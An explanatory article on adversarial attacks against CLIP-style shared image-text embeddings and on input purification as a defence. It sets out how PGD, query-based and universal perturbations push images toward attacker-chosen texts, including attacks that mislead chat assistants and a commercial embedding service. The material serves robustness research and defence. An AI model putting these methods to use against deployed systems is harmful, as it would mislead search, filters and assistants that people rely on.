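# Adversarial robustness of shared image-text embeddings and defence by input purification

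## Shared image-text embeddings, small perturbations and the idea of purification

A shared embedding is a vector space in which related images and texts lie close together. Two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, map inputs into this space by turning each one into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to about a thousand long. That list is the input's embedding, and software can compare a photograph with a sentence by comparing their embeddings. Image search, image classification, captioning and image generation all use such embeddings.

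Like most neural networks for vision, the encoders are vulnerable to image changes too small to see. An attacker can use such a change to move an image's embedding next to that of an unrelated text, and every program that uses the embedding will then treat the image as if the text described it. One defence is purification, in which a step called a purifier tries to remove the change from the image or its embedding, leaving the encoder unchanged. The main alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on attacked images.

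### Two encoders, one space

The best-known shared embedding is that of CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a language model to predict each image's caption word by word, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occurred, not their order. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image with its whole text, which improved efficiency by another factor of four.

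Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and CLIP scales every embedding to length one. Cross-modal alignment is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a text (the term is unrelated to aligning AI with human values).

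Training of this kind goes by the name contrastive, because each step sets true pairs against false ones. CLIP's training takes a batch of $N$ pairs, encodes all the images and all the texts, and computes the cosine of every image with every text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives a table of over a billion cosines. The $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs and should go up; the other $N^2-N$ should go down. With $u_n$ for the embedding of image $n$ and $v_n$ for that of its text, the quantity to minimise is

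$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n,v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{\cos(u_n,v_m)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n,v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{\cos(u_m,v_n)/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $n$ among the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $n$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine affect these probabilities. Training adjusts it along with the encoders, and Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$, which multiplies the cosines, at 100 because training became unstable above that.

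The formula rewards a true pair for scoring higher than the false pairs, but sets no target for its cosine. A true pair can score quite low as long as the false pairs score lower, which will matter for the attacks.

Once trained, the two encoders can sort images into categories without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a cat", and encodes each sentence once. The predicted category is the one whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

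In an invented example, a photograph of a cat has cosine 0.27 with "a photo of a cat", 0.24 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.20 with "a photo of a truck". The classifier multiplies these by 100 to get scores of 27, 24 and 20. It then raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of about 95% for cat, 5% for dog and 0.1% for truck. The cosines for cat and dog differ by only 0.03, so lowering the cat's by 0.02 and raising the dog's by 0.02 changes the answer to dog, with a probability of 73%.

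The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. A bare label can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs, has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine), and single words are rare among the training captions. Writing "A photo of a" before the label raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences per class raised it by another 3.5. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly without using any of its training labels, which matches the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

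### One embedding, many tasks

*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) extends the same idea to six kinds of input in one space: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Collecting data in which all six occur together is hardly feasible, so Girdhar and colleagues paired each of the other types only with images, again using a contrastive loss. The sounds, for instance, came from video soundtracks. Texts and sounds both end up near the matching images, and therefore near each other, which Girdhar and colleagues call emergent alignment. On a set of recordings in 50 classes, ImageBind picked the right text label 66.9% of the time without training on any audio-text pairs. AudioCLIP, which had trained on such pairs, reached 68.6%.

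ImageBind's image and text encoders come from OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. Girdhar and colleagues kept both encoders frozen while they trained the rest of the model, and its 77.7% on ImageNet matches OpenCLIP's own result. An experiment that attacks images given to ImageBind and scores them against texts is therefore, in effect, an experiment on one large OpenCLIP model. It is weaker evidence about shared embeddings in general than readers might expect from a model with six input types.

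Other programs can use the embeddings without retraining. Detic is an object detector that normally takes a text embedding describing what to find. When Girdhar and colleagues gave it ImageBind's embedding of a barking sound instead, it detected the dog. They also gave sound embeddings to a version of the image generator DALL-E 2 and got plausible pictures.

In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) describe such systems as having two stages. An encoder $\theta$ computes the embedding $e=\theta(x)$, and a downstream model $\phi$ computes the output $y=\phi(e)$, which may be a label, a search result, a paragraph or a picture. The term "regenerated image" refers to a picture generated from an embedding, as distinct from the image a purifier outputs. Encoders are expensive to train, so many builders use the same few. The downstream model receives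 only $e$, so it cannot check a wrong embedding against the original image, and an attacker who can control $e$ does not need to know what $\phi$ is. Zhang and colleagues call an image altered to exploit this an adversarial illusion. They call the ordinary closeness of related inputs organic alignment, which here means the cosine similarity between an unaltered image and a text that accurately describes it.

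### Perturbations and how attackers find them

A perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small numbers, one for each pixel value, that an attacker adds to an image $x$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ sets its maximum size. Most experiments measure size with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Ordinary image files store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most four steps.

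The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget on it limits the total change instead. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.1. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 6.1 could make that change, or could change just 37 values from their minimum to their maximum. Because the two kinds of budget permit different attacks, a defence that works under one may fail under the other.

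A perturbation budget of 1/255 is enough to overturn CLIP's predictions, according to an earlier finding by Mao and colleagues cited in *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025), a synthesis of eight papers on defending models like CLIP.

Real attackers are mostly not bound by such budgets. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images and used no optimisation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They still defend them because a budget makes a claim precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. But success within a budget doesn't show that a system is safe outside it.

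An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, so in a shared embedding it only has to push the image away from its true description. A targeted attack has to cause a particular wrong answer, which means bringing the image close to a chosen text $y$. Zhang and colleagues do this by minimising $1-\cos(\theta(x+\delta),\theta(y))$. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out but give the attacker more control over the result.

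The standard method for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ tells, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every value one small step in the useful direction, puts any value that has left the budget back on its edge, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

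$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\right)\right).$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every value moves by the full $\alpha$. $\Pi$ projects the result back into $S$, the set of allowed perturbations. For example, if a pixel value started at 100 and the budget is four pixel levels, a move to 106 becomes 104. A targeted attack replaces the plus sign with a minus because the attacker wants to reduce the distance to the chosen text. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

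Some evidence suggests that PGD is a fair test of what an attack can achieve using gradients. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But they ran these experiments on ordinary classifiers, whose gradients an attacker can compute and use, which may not be possible when a purifier is placed in front of the classifier.

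An attacker needs the encoder's weights to compute the gradient. With full access to the model, known as the white-box setting, the attacker can use PGD directly. The weights of OpenCLIP and ImageBind are public, so anyone can mount a white-box attack on them.

An attacker without the target model's weights may still be able to run PGD on a similar surrogate model, or on several surrogates together, and the altered image often misleads the target too. NIST cites several papers which found that different networks have overlapping boundaries between classes. How well an attack transfers depends on how similar the two models are, which the attacker may not know beforehand.

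Other attackers can only send queries and see the answers. If the answers include scores, they can estimate the gradient from many slightly different queries, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. If they see only the final label, they have to search along the boundary between two classes. NIST reports that recent methods against classifiers typically need under 1,000 queries. Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by starting the query search from an image that already misleads the surrogates. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence that withstands attackers with full access also withstands these weaker ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

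### Models that rebuild an image

Most purifiers pass the image through a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Three kinds come up repeatedly.

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The first compresses the image into a short code and the second rebuilds the image from the code, and training reduces the difference between what goes in and what comes out. Since the code is much smaller than the image, the pair has to spend it on structure that many training images have in common, and fine detail gets lost. The hope is that the perturbation gets lost with it. Nothing in the training guarantees this. (The compressing half is also called an encoder, but it is a different network from the one that computes the shared embedding.)

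The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), replaces the single code with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over codes. The model draws a random code from this distribution and rebuilds the image from it. The tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) describes the training objective as a reconstruction error plus a regularising term. The regularising term pulls every image's distribution towards one common Gaussian, so that neighbouring codes give similar pictures. The random draw is useful for purification because sending the same image through ten times produces ten slightly different copies, and a defender can pool the ten resulting answers.

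A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes images with more and more random noise until nothing else is left, and the network learns to undo this one small step at a time. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise. To purify an existing picture, one starts partway. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, take the attacked image $x_a$ and form

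$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha(t^*)$, a different quantity from the step size above, falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen amount of noise $t^*$ grows. At $\alpha=0.9$ the image enters with weight 0.95 and the noise with weight 0.32. The noise drowns the perturbation, which is faint and local, while the large shapes survive, and the denoising steps then fill in plausible detail around those shapes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* calls the method DiffPure.

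The choice of $t^*$ requires care. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also removes the image's content, so the model produces a convincing picture of something else.

### What a purifier has to achieve

A purifier should restore the right answer when an image has been attacked and leave the answer unchanged when it hasn't. It usually can't detect whether an image has been attacked, so it processes every image the same way. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on attacked images, measures the first aim and is meaningful only when the attack and its perturbation budget are specified. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images with the defence switched on, measures the second.

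Either aim is trivial to meet alone. A purifier that leaves every image unchanged preserves clean accuracy but gives no protection. Replacing every image with the same grey square removes all perturbations, but it also makes the classifier useless. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that receive the attacker's chosen label, can therefore mislead on its own. The grey square reduces it to almost zero, even though the images don't get the correct label either.

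How much of the embedding a purifier must restore depends on the task. In the cat example, the embedding of the purified image (the purifier's output) only has to lie closer to "cat" than to "dog" or "truck". A generator that makes a picture from the embedding uses all of it, so the picture may still be wrong when the label is right. High accuracy on a short list of labels is therefore only limited evidence that a purifier works for an embedding used in many tasks.

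Purification is attractive because it needs no retraining. Nie and colleagues stress that their diffusion model learns from clean images alone, without reference to any attack or classifier, so adding it in front of an existing system should give some protection against unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training tends to protect best against the attacks used in training. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) move the cleaning step from the pixels to CLIP's embedding. They describe purification as usually slower each time the system runs, and often weaker than adversarial training against the attacks that the training covered.

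### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Whether a purifier $P$ works depends heavily on whether the attacker took it into account. A fixed attack looks for a $\delta$ that misleads the undefended encoder, $\theta(x+\delta)$, and the experimenter then tests whether passing $x+\delta$ through $P$ restores the right answer. An adaptive attack looks for a $\delta$ that misleads the encoder and purifier together, $\theta(P(x+\delta))$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it, and limited only by the stated threat model.

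A fixed attack gives the purifier a large advantage, because PGD has tuned the perturbation to one exact computation and almost any disturbance of the input may spoil the tuning. If the perturbation fails after purification, this particular $\delta$ was fragile, but another $\delta$ of the same size might still pass through $P$ and fool the model. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to fixed attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and consider a test with nothing else "of very limited utility". Their reasoning follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows the system. The defender may keep some secrets, including the random numbers that diffusion models and variational autoencoders draw afresh for every image, so the attacker knows how the purifier draws its noise but can't predict the values.

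An attacker's knowledge of the encoder doesn't determine whether the attack is adaptive. A paper may describe an attack as white-box because the attacker had every weight of the encoder, but the attack is still fixed if the attacker didn't know about the purifier. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly to include knowledge of the defences, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether an attack was fixed or adaptive.

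One reason to run the weaker test is that the stronger one is difficult. The attacker has to compute gradients back through every denoising step of the diffusion purifier, and Nie and colleagues note that the memory needed to do this naively grows in proportion to the number of steps. Earlier work on purification avoided the problem by using approximate gradients or gradient-free attacks. That can lead to gradient obfuscation, in which a defence, or the code that tests it, gives the attacker useless gradients. PGD then fails and robust accuracy looks high, even though harmful perturbations still exist and a better attack could find them.

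Robust accuracy also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the worst result. If one attack misleads the model on half of the images and a second misleads it on the other half, averaging over the attacks gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but scoring each image by its worst result gives zero.

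A defence can fail even when its inventors have tried to test it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen such defences that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be carefully tailored to each defence.

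## Attack experiments: how an invisible change moves an image to the wrong text

Zhang and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2024) measured how far a small perturbation can move an image within a shared embedding. They paired each of 100 random ImageNet photographs with a randomly chosen label, written as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. For each pair, they used PGD to minimise one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the photograph and the wrong text. Random pairing leaves few easy targets. A photograph of a wolf might be paired with "A photo of a teapot", which is a harder target than "A photo of a husky".

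The attackers had the weights of both encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. AudioCLIP embeds images, texts and sounds, and is built on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The success rates are for zero-shot classification.

| Budget | ImageBind: cosine with target | ImageBind: success | AudioCLIP: cosine with target | AudioCLIP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
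| 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 8/255 | 0.92 | 100% | 0.73 | 100% |
| 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |
| 32/255 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.81 | 100% |

Before the attack, ImageBind gave 67% of the photographs their true label and AudioCLIP only 27%. Changing each pixel value by at most one level was enough to make both models produce the attacker's label more reliably than they had produced the right one. Success reaches 100% at 4/255, and larger budgets only bring the embedding closer to the text. (With 100 photographs, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 97%, which hardly matters here.)

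### Closer to the text than a true image

The cosine between an unaltered photograph and its own label, called the organic alignment, averaged 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. ImageBind's average corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. An unrelated label is at about 85 degrees, so the gap between right and wrong labels in ImageBind averages about twelve degrees.

Organic alignment can be this weak because contrastive training sets no target for the cosine similarity of a true pair. Image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), so even a perfect caption's embedding is far from its image's embedding.

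That leaves a large empty area around every text, which an attacker can use. PGD directly raises the cosine with one chosen text and can push it past 0.29. At a budget of 16/255, the attacked photographs were about 17 degrees from the target text, while real photographs of the target object would be at about 73 degrees. Zhang and colleagues report that in each of their white-box experiments they could produce illusions closer to the target than the target's true counterpart. An image search that ranks pictures by their cosine with the query would therefore list the illusion above every genuine result.

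The standard deviation of the cosines was 0.15 at the smallest budget, 1/255, and 0.02 at 16/255. At 1/255, seven of the 100 photographs did not get the target label.

The classifier's confidence gives no warning either. Suppose the true label keeps its cosine of 0.29 after an attack at 1/255, while the target reaches 0.57. If the classifier multiplies cosines by 100, as in the earlier cat example, the scores are 29 and 57, and the target's probability is over a trillion times that of the true label. The top label for a real photograph almost never leads by such a margin.

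The attack also works where alignment is only emergent, as between sounds and texts in ImageBind, where the organic alignment is just 0.11. Zhang and colleagues altered sound recordings in the same way, and every recording received the chosen text label when the audio perturbation budget was moderate or larger.

### How 150,528 small changes add up

Shifting each pixel value by at most one level turned the embedding by about 30 degrees on average, because the attacker changes all 150,528 values in the image at once.

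Let $g_i$ be the slope of the cosine with respect to pixel value $i$, meaning how fast the cosine rises as that value rises. For small changes, the effects of the separate values roughly add up:

$$\Delta\cos\approx\sum_{i} g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The attacker gets the largest sum by raising each value with a positive slope and lowering each value with a negative slope, always by the full budget. Then no term cancels another, and the total is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

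In ImageBind, the cosine similarity with the target rose from 0.089 to 0.574 at a budget of 1/255. That gain of 0.485 averages 0.0000032 for each of the 150,528 values, so changing one value alone would make no practical difference.

If someone changes every value by the same amount but chooses up or down by tossing a coin, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is 388 here, so the cosine shifts by about 388 × 0.0000032, or 0.0012. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the chosen signs shift the cosine about 388 times as much as the random ones.

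This calculation is only a rough estimate. Encoders aren't linear, some pixels matter far more than others, and the slopes change as the image changes, which is why PGD recomputes them at every step. It also fails for larger budgets. At four times the budget, it gives a gain of 1.9, which would push the cosine above its maximum of 1, while the measured gain was 0.78.

Measurements show the gap between random and chosen changes. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues tested a classifier built on DINOv2, an image-only encoder. It correctly classified 96.3% of unaltered images, 95.8% after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring. Its accuracy fell to zero after an attack with a typical change of about 2.5 pixel levels.

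Thermal images have one channel instead of three, so by the counting argument they should be harder to attack, and ImageBind's were. With only two labels, "Person" and "Street", attack success was 39% at 1/255, barely above the 32% without any attack, and reached 100% at 8/255. The smaller number of pixel values, which Zhang and colleagues offer as one possible reason, can't be the main one. At 1/255 the cosine with the target rose by 0.015, about a thirtieth of the gain for colour photographs, whereas a third as many values should reduce the gain only by roughly a factor of three. ImageBind uses a separate encoder for thermal images, and its weak alignment with text even before an attack (0.08 for true pairs) may matter more.

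### Pictures and sentences made from the embedding

Zhang and colleagues tested whether illusions also mislead programs that use the whole embedding. They passed embeddings from ImageBind to BindDiffusion, an image generator, and had an ordinary image classifier label the generated images. The budget was 16/255.

For images regenerated from illusions, the classifier ranked the attacker's label first in 64% of cases and in the top five in 92%. It never ranked the original photograph's label first. For images regenerated from the embeddings of unaltered photographs, it ranked the correct label first in only 42% of cases and in the top five in 64%. One reason for the difference may be that the attack targets the class label alone, whereas a real photograph's embedding also reflects the background, the pose and other content.

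The baseline figures call for some caution, because a baseline of 42% is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that they evaluated the attack only on photographs for which the generator gave a correctly classified picture. They also describe the generator's output as rather poor even without an attack, and expect better generators to make the attack more effective.

They ran the same classifier directly on the illusions, without going through ImageBind. It gave 77% of them the original label, compared with 85% of the unaltered photographs, and gave none of them the target label. So another network could still recognise the original content in most of the illusions, and the perturbation had worked on ImageBind's encoder specifically. A perturbation of 16/255 is about 6% of the full brightness range, so the "invisible" change may be faintly noticeable in smooth areas such as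 sky.

In the test with generated text, Zhang and colleagues aligned thermal street scenes with a single sentence, "A criminal with a gun", and asked PandaGPT, a chat model that accepts ImageBind embeddings, what was in the image. They used the encoder for ordinary images because PandaGPT handles thermal embeddings badly. GPT-4o judged whether each answer described anything unsafe. It flagged none of the answers about the original images and 68% of those about the illusions, according to the results table and the group's conference slides, though the paper's running text gives 64%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with regenerated images, because it used only one target sentence and an answer could count as unsafe without mentioning a criminal or a gun.

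### Transfer to other encoders

All of these attacks required the encoder's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well illusions computed on a surrogate encoder work on other encoders. They used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and four encoders from two families. ImageBind and one OpenCLIP model are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and compare them with one another. AudioCLIP and a second OpenCLIP model use ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image.

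| Illusion computed on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Illusions transferred almost perfectly within a model family and almost never between families. The success within families is less impressive because the models are closely related. ImageBind's image encoder comes from OpenCLIP, so those two may be nearly the same model. AudioCLIP began as a CLIP model and was then trained further. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version, and the table reports results for a partially trained version that its makers provide for compatibility with CLIP.

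In their slides, Zhang and colleagues sum up the last row as a 97.5% success rate against all the victim models, which is the average of the four numbers. But two of the four victims are the OpenCLIP models on which they computed the illusions, so those two scores of 100% are white-box results. The other two victims, ImageBind and the partially trained AudioCLIP, are each closely related to one of the surrogates. The row does show that a single perturbation can fool two very different architectures at once, which was far from obvious given the zeros above it. It doesn't show whether such a perturbation would work on an encoder unrelated to both.

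Pulfer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between 18 image encoders without text halves and found that transfer was rare and inconsistent. It was more likely between models of different sizes trained by the same method, but still unreliable. They also tested encoders adapted for a new task, which is how most builders use public models. When adaptation added a few small trainable parts and left the original weights unchanged, images attacked on the public DINOv2 still cut accuracy to 10.4%. When adaptation retrained all the weights, accuracy on the same images was 92.4%. This fits the AudioCLIP result, where illusions made on the original model also failed after further training.

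### Attacks that only send queries

Zhang and colleagues adapted the Square attack, an existing random-search method, for attackers who can only query the encoder. Their version rewards closeness to the target text and distance from other labels. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

The attack misled ImageBind on 98% of the images, using 18,942 queries on average, and AudioCLIP on all of them, using 4,112. Both figures are much higher than the roughly 1,000 queries that NIST reports for recent attacks on ordinary classifiers, though an attacker can reuse a prepared image many times.

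The search stopped as soon as the classifier gave the target label, and at that point the average cosine with the target in ImageBind was 0.26, below the organic alignment of 0.29. An illusion has to be closer to the target text than to any other label, including the photograph's own, but it doesn't have to be as close as a true image would be. Rejecting any image with a suspiciously high cosine, say above 0.5, is therefore not an adequate defence, because it would catch most of the white-box illusions but none that stop at ordinary values.

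Illusions need a higher cosine to mislead image generation than to mislead classification. At a cosine of 0.26, none of the regenerated images had the target as their first label. When Zhang and colleagues let the search run for all 100,000 queries, the cosine rose to 0.37 and 38% of the regenerated images got the target label. At the white-box cosine of 0.96, 64% did. Classification success stayed at 98% throughout, so it poorly predicts how the same illusion affects a generator.

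The last target was Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding service, whose design is secret. The query attack alone succeeded on 30% of 50 images, with an average of 20,919 queries. Illusions from the two OpenCLIP models transferred directly in only 3% of cases, but using them as starting points for the query attack raised its success rate to 42% and lowered the average to 18,019 queries. At Amazon's prices, that came to about a dollar per image.

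With 50 images, the 42% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so the gain from 30% could be partly chance. The attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.42 with the target, below the organic alignment of 0.47 for true pairs. Zhang and colleagues guess that either Titan derives in part from CLIP or their combined method works beyond related encoders, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. Still, the 42% result against Titan, a closed commercial product, is the closest in the paper to a realistic attack.

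### Attacks on the features alone

Several later papers use no target text and only try to move the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. Pulfer and colleagues call such attacks task-agnostic, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the program that will use the embedding or about any text encoder. Their method first subtracts the average embedding of many images, because some encoders' embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, which makes raw cosines uninformative. It then lowers the cosine between the resulting embeddings of the attacked and original images.

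The same typical change of about 2.5 pixel levels reduced CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs from 55.95% to 0.03%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The true label was among CLIP's top five guesses for 0.21% of the images, also below the 0.5% expected by chance, so the attack had pushed the images away from their true labels rather than just making the predictions random.

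The same approach works on chat assistants that accept images, since many of them process the image with a CLIP-type encoder. Google's assistant PaliGemma combines the encoder SigLIP with a much larger language model. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP alone, PaliGemma's CIDEr score, which measures how well its captions agree with captions written by people, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, but one can guess those answers without seeing the picture.

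*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a targeted version, in which an attack through the vision encoder makes an assistant call a military tank an ambulance. The attack requires considerably less computation when the language model is left out of the calculation. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates approaching 100% for attacks designed to produce a particular caption from LLaVA, an open assistant that uses the original CLIP encoder.

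### One perturbation for every image

Each perturbation described so far was made for a single image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for a universal perturbation, one pattern that misleads encoders when added to any image. They computed it on up to 64 public CLIP-type encoders, focusing at each step on those it had misled least so far. They then tested it on nine other encoders at a budget of 12/255.

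The attack success rate here is the relative fall in a score, $(s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{adv}})/s_{\text{clean}}$. Unlike the rate in the tables above, it does not depend on a chosen label. It averaged 75.6% over eight sets of images and 63.4% on ImageNet, where an encoder with an accuracy of 70% would fall to about 26%. A pattern computed on a single encoder achieved 48.4%. The rate rose to 69.2% with 16 encoders to draw on, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64, so most of the gain came by 16 encoders.

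The nine test encoders differed in architecture, size, training method and training data, so they provide much stronger evidence of transfer than the four related encoders in Zhang and colleagues' table. Huang and colleagues found that patterns computed on vision transformers also work on convolutional encoders, though the reverse worked badly, whereas the earlier table has only zeros and a single 1% between the two families. The results can differ because the earlier attack had to move each image to one specific text, while the universal pattern only had to prevent the right answer, and two encoders can fail on the same image without giving the same wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also made targeted universal patterns and show cases in which an assistant's answer follows the chosen text, but their main comparisons are all untargeted.

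The pattern's effect varied across assistants. It cut caption scores on a standard set of photographs by 64% for BLIP2, 53% for OpenFlamingo, 30% for LLaVA and 29% for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's score on one set of questions fell by only 4%.

The patterns' appearance hints at why they transfer. Many look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless lettering, although the encoders match them to unrelated things such as cheese. The patterns become clearer to the human eye as more encoders contribute. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial photographs yield patterns that resemble such photographs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the patterns are closely related to the training data. If so, encoders trained on similar pictures from the internet may share the weakness even when their architectures differ.

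### Does an attack on one sentence carry over to others?

An untargeted attack on CLIP usually pushes the image away from one sentence, such as "A photo of a dog". In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the image also moves away from other descriptions of a dog. They used this attack on photographs of six kinds of animal, and the cosine similarity with the standard sentence fell for every one.

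Then they scored the same images against richer descriptions from a language model, such as that a platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill. Only 64.8% of the attacked images scored lower than the originals. The share was 28.6% with a second measure, which also compares the descriptions with separate patches of the image. The attack left the other images' scores unchanged or raised them.

The first figure is a cleaner test of wording than the second, because cutting an image into patches may itself break up a perturbation that PGD tuned to the whole image. Neither figure measures how often the predicted class changes, since a class's score can rise or fall without changing which class scores highest.

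Zhang, Huang and colleagues respond with what they call a semantic-ensemble attack, which lowers the image's average cosine similarity with several descriptions of its class. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter keeps the five closest to the class name to exclude mistakes such as a dog with wings. They use the attack to produce training images for their fine-tuning method, SAFT, but don't report its success rate on an ordinary CLIP model. The evidence that the attack is stronger is indirect, since it comes from encoders trained on these images, which resist other attacks better.

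Their experiments do include an encoder without any such protection, a CLIP model that they fine-tuned only on unaltered images. An ordinary attack at 1/255 reduced its average accuracy over 15 sets of images from 52.7% to 6.6%. So attacks on a single sentence still greatly reduce accuracy when the classifier uses a similar sentence.

The finding probably matters less for strong targeted illusions. At 16/255, an illusion in ImageBind is about 17 degrees from its target sentence. Suppose a rewording of the target has a cosine of 0.9 with it, which is an angle of 26 degrees. The illusion is then at most 17 + 26 = 43 degrees from the rewording, so their cosine is at least 0.73, still far above the 0.29 of a true pair. An illusion from the query attack has a cosine of 0.26, already below that of a true pair, so a change of wording could well undo it.

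A targeted attacker needs to move an image towards the target text and also away from its original meaning, which may otherwise survive. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) attacks CLIP and two fine-tuned versions of it using an objective with one term that raises the image's cosine similarity with the target text and another that lowers its similarity with the true class.

### Attacks in real use

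Zhang and colleagues point out that many systems process content from strangers, including search engines, recommendation systems, and assistants that read web pages and e-mail. Someone could use an illusion to place a picture in unrelated search results, hide harmful material from an automatic filter, or raise a false alarm. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how images that steer an assistant's answers could spread spam, misinformation or spin.

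These things could happen, but none of the three most detailed attack papers here, by Zhang, Pulfer and Huang, each with colleagues, reports anyone using such an image against a working system outside research. The attack on Titan comes closest, but the researchers sent the queries themselves and built the classifier that the illusions misled. The lack of reports isn't strong evidence that there are no cases, since an illusion looks like an ordinary picture and people rarely examine the pixels after a bad search result. Criminals may also not have needed anything this elaborate, since the phishing attackers in the study that NIST describes got by with cropping and blurring.

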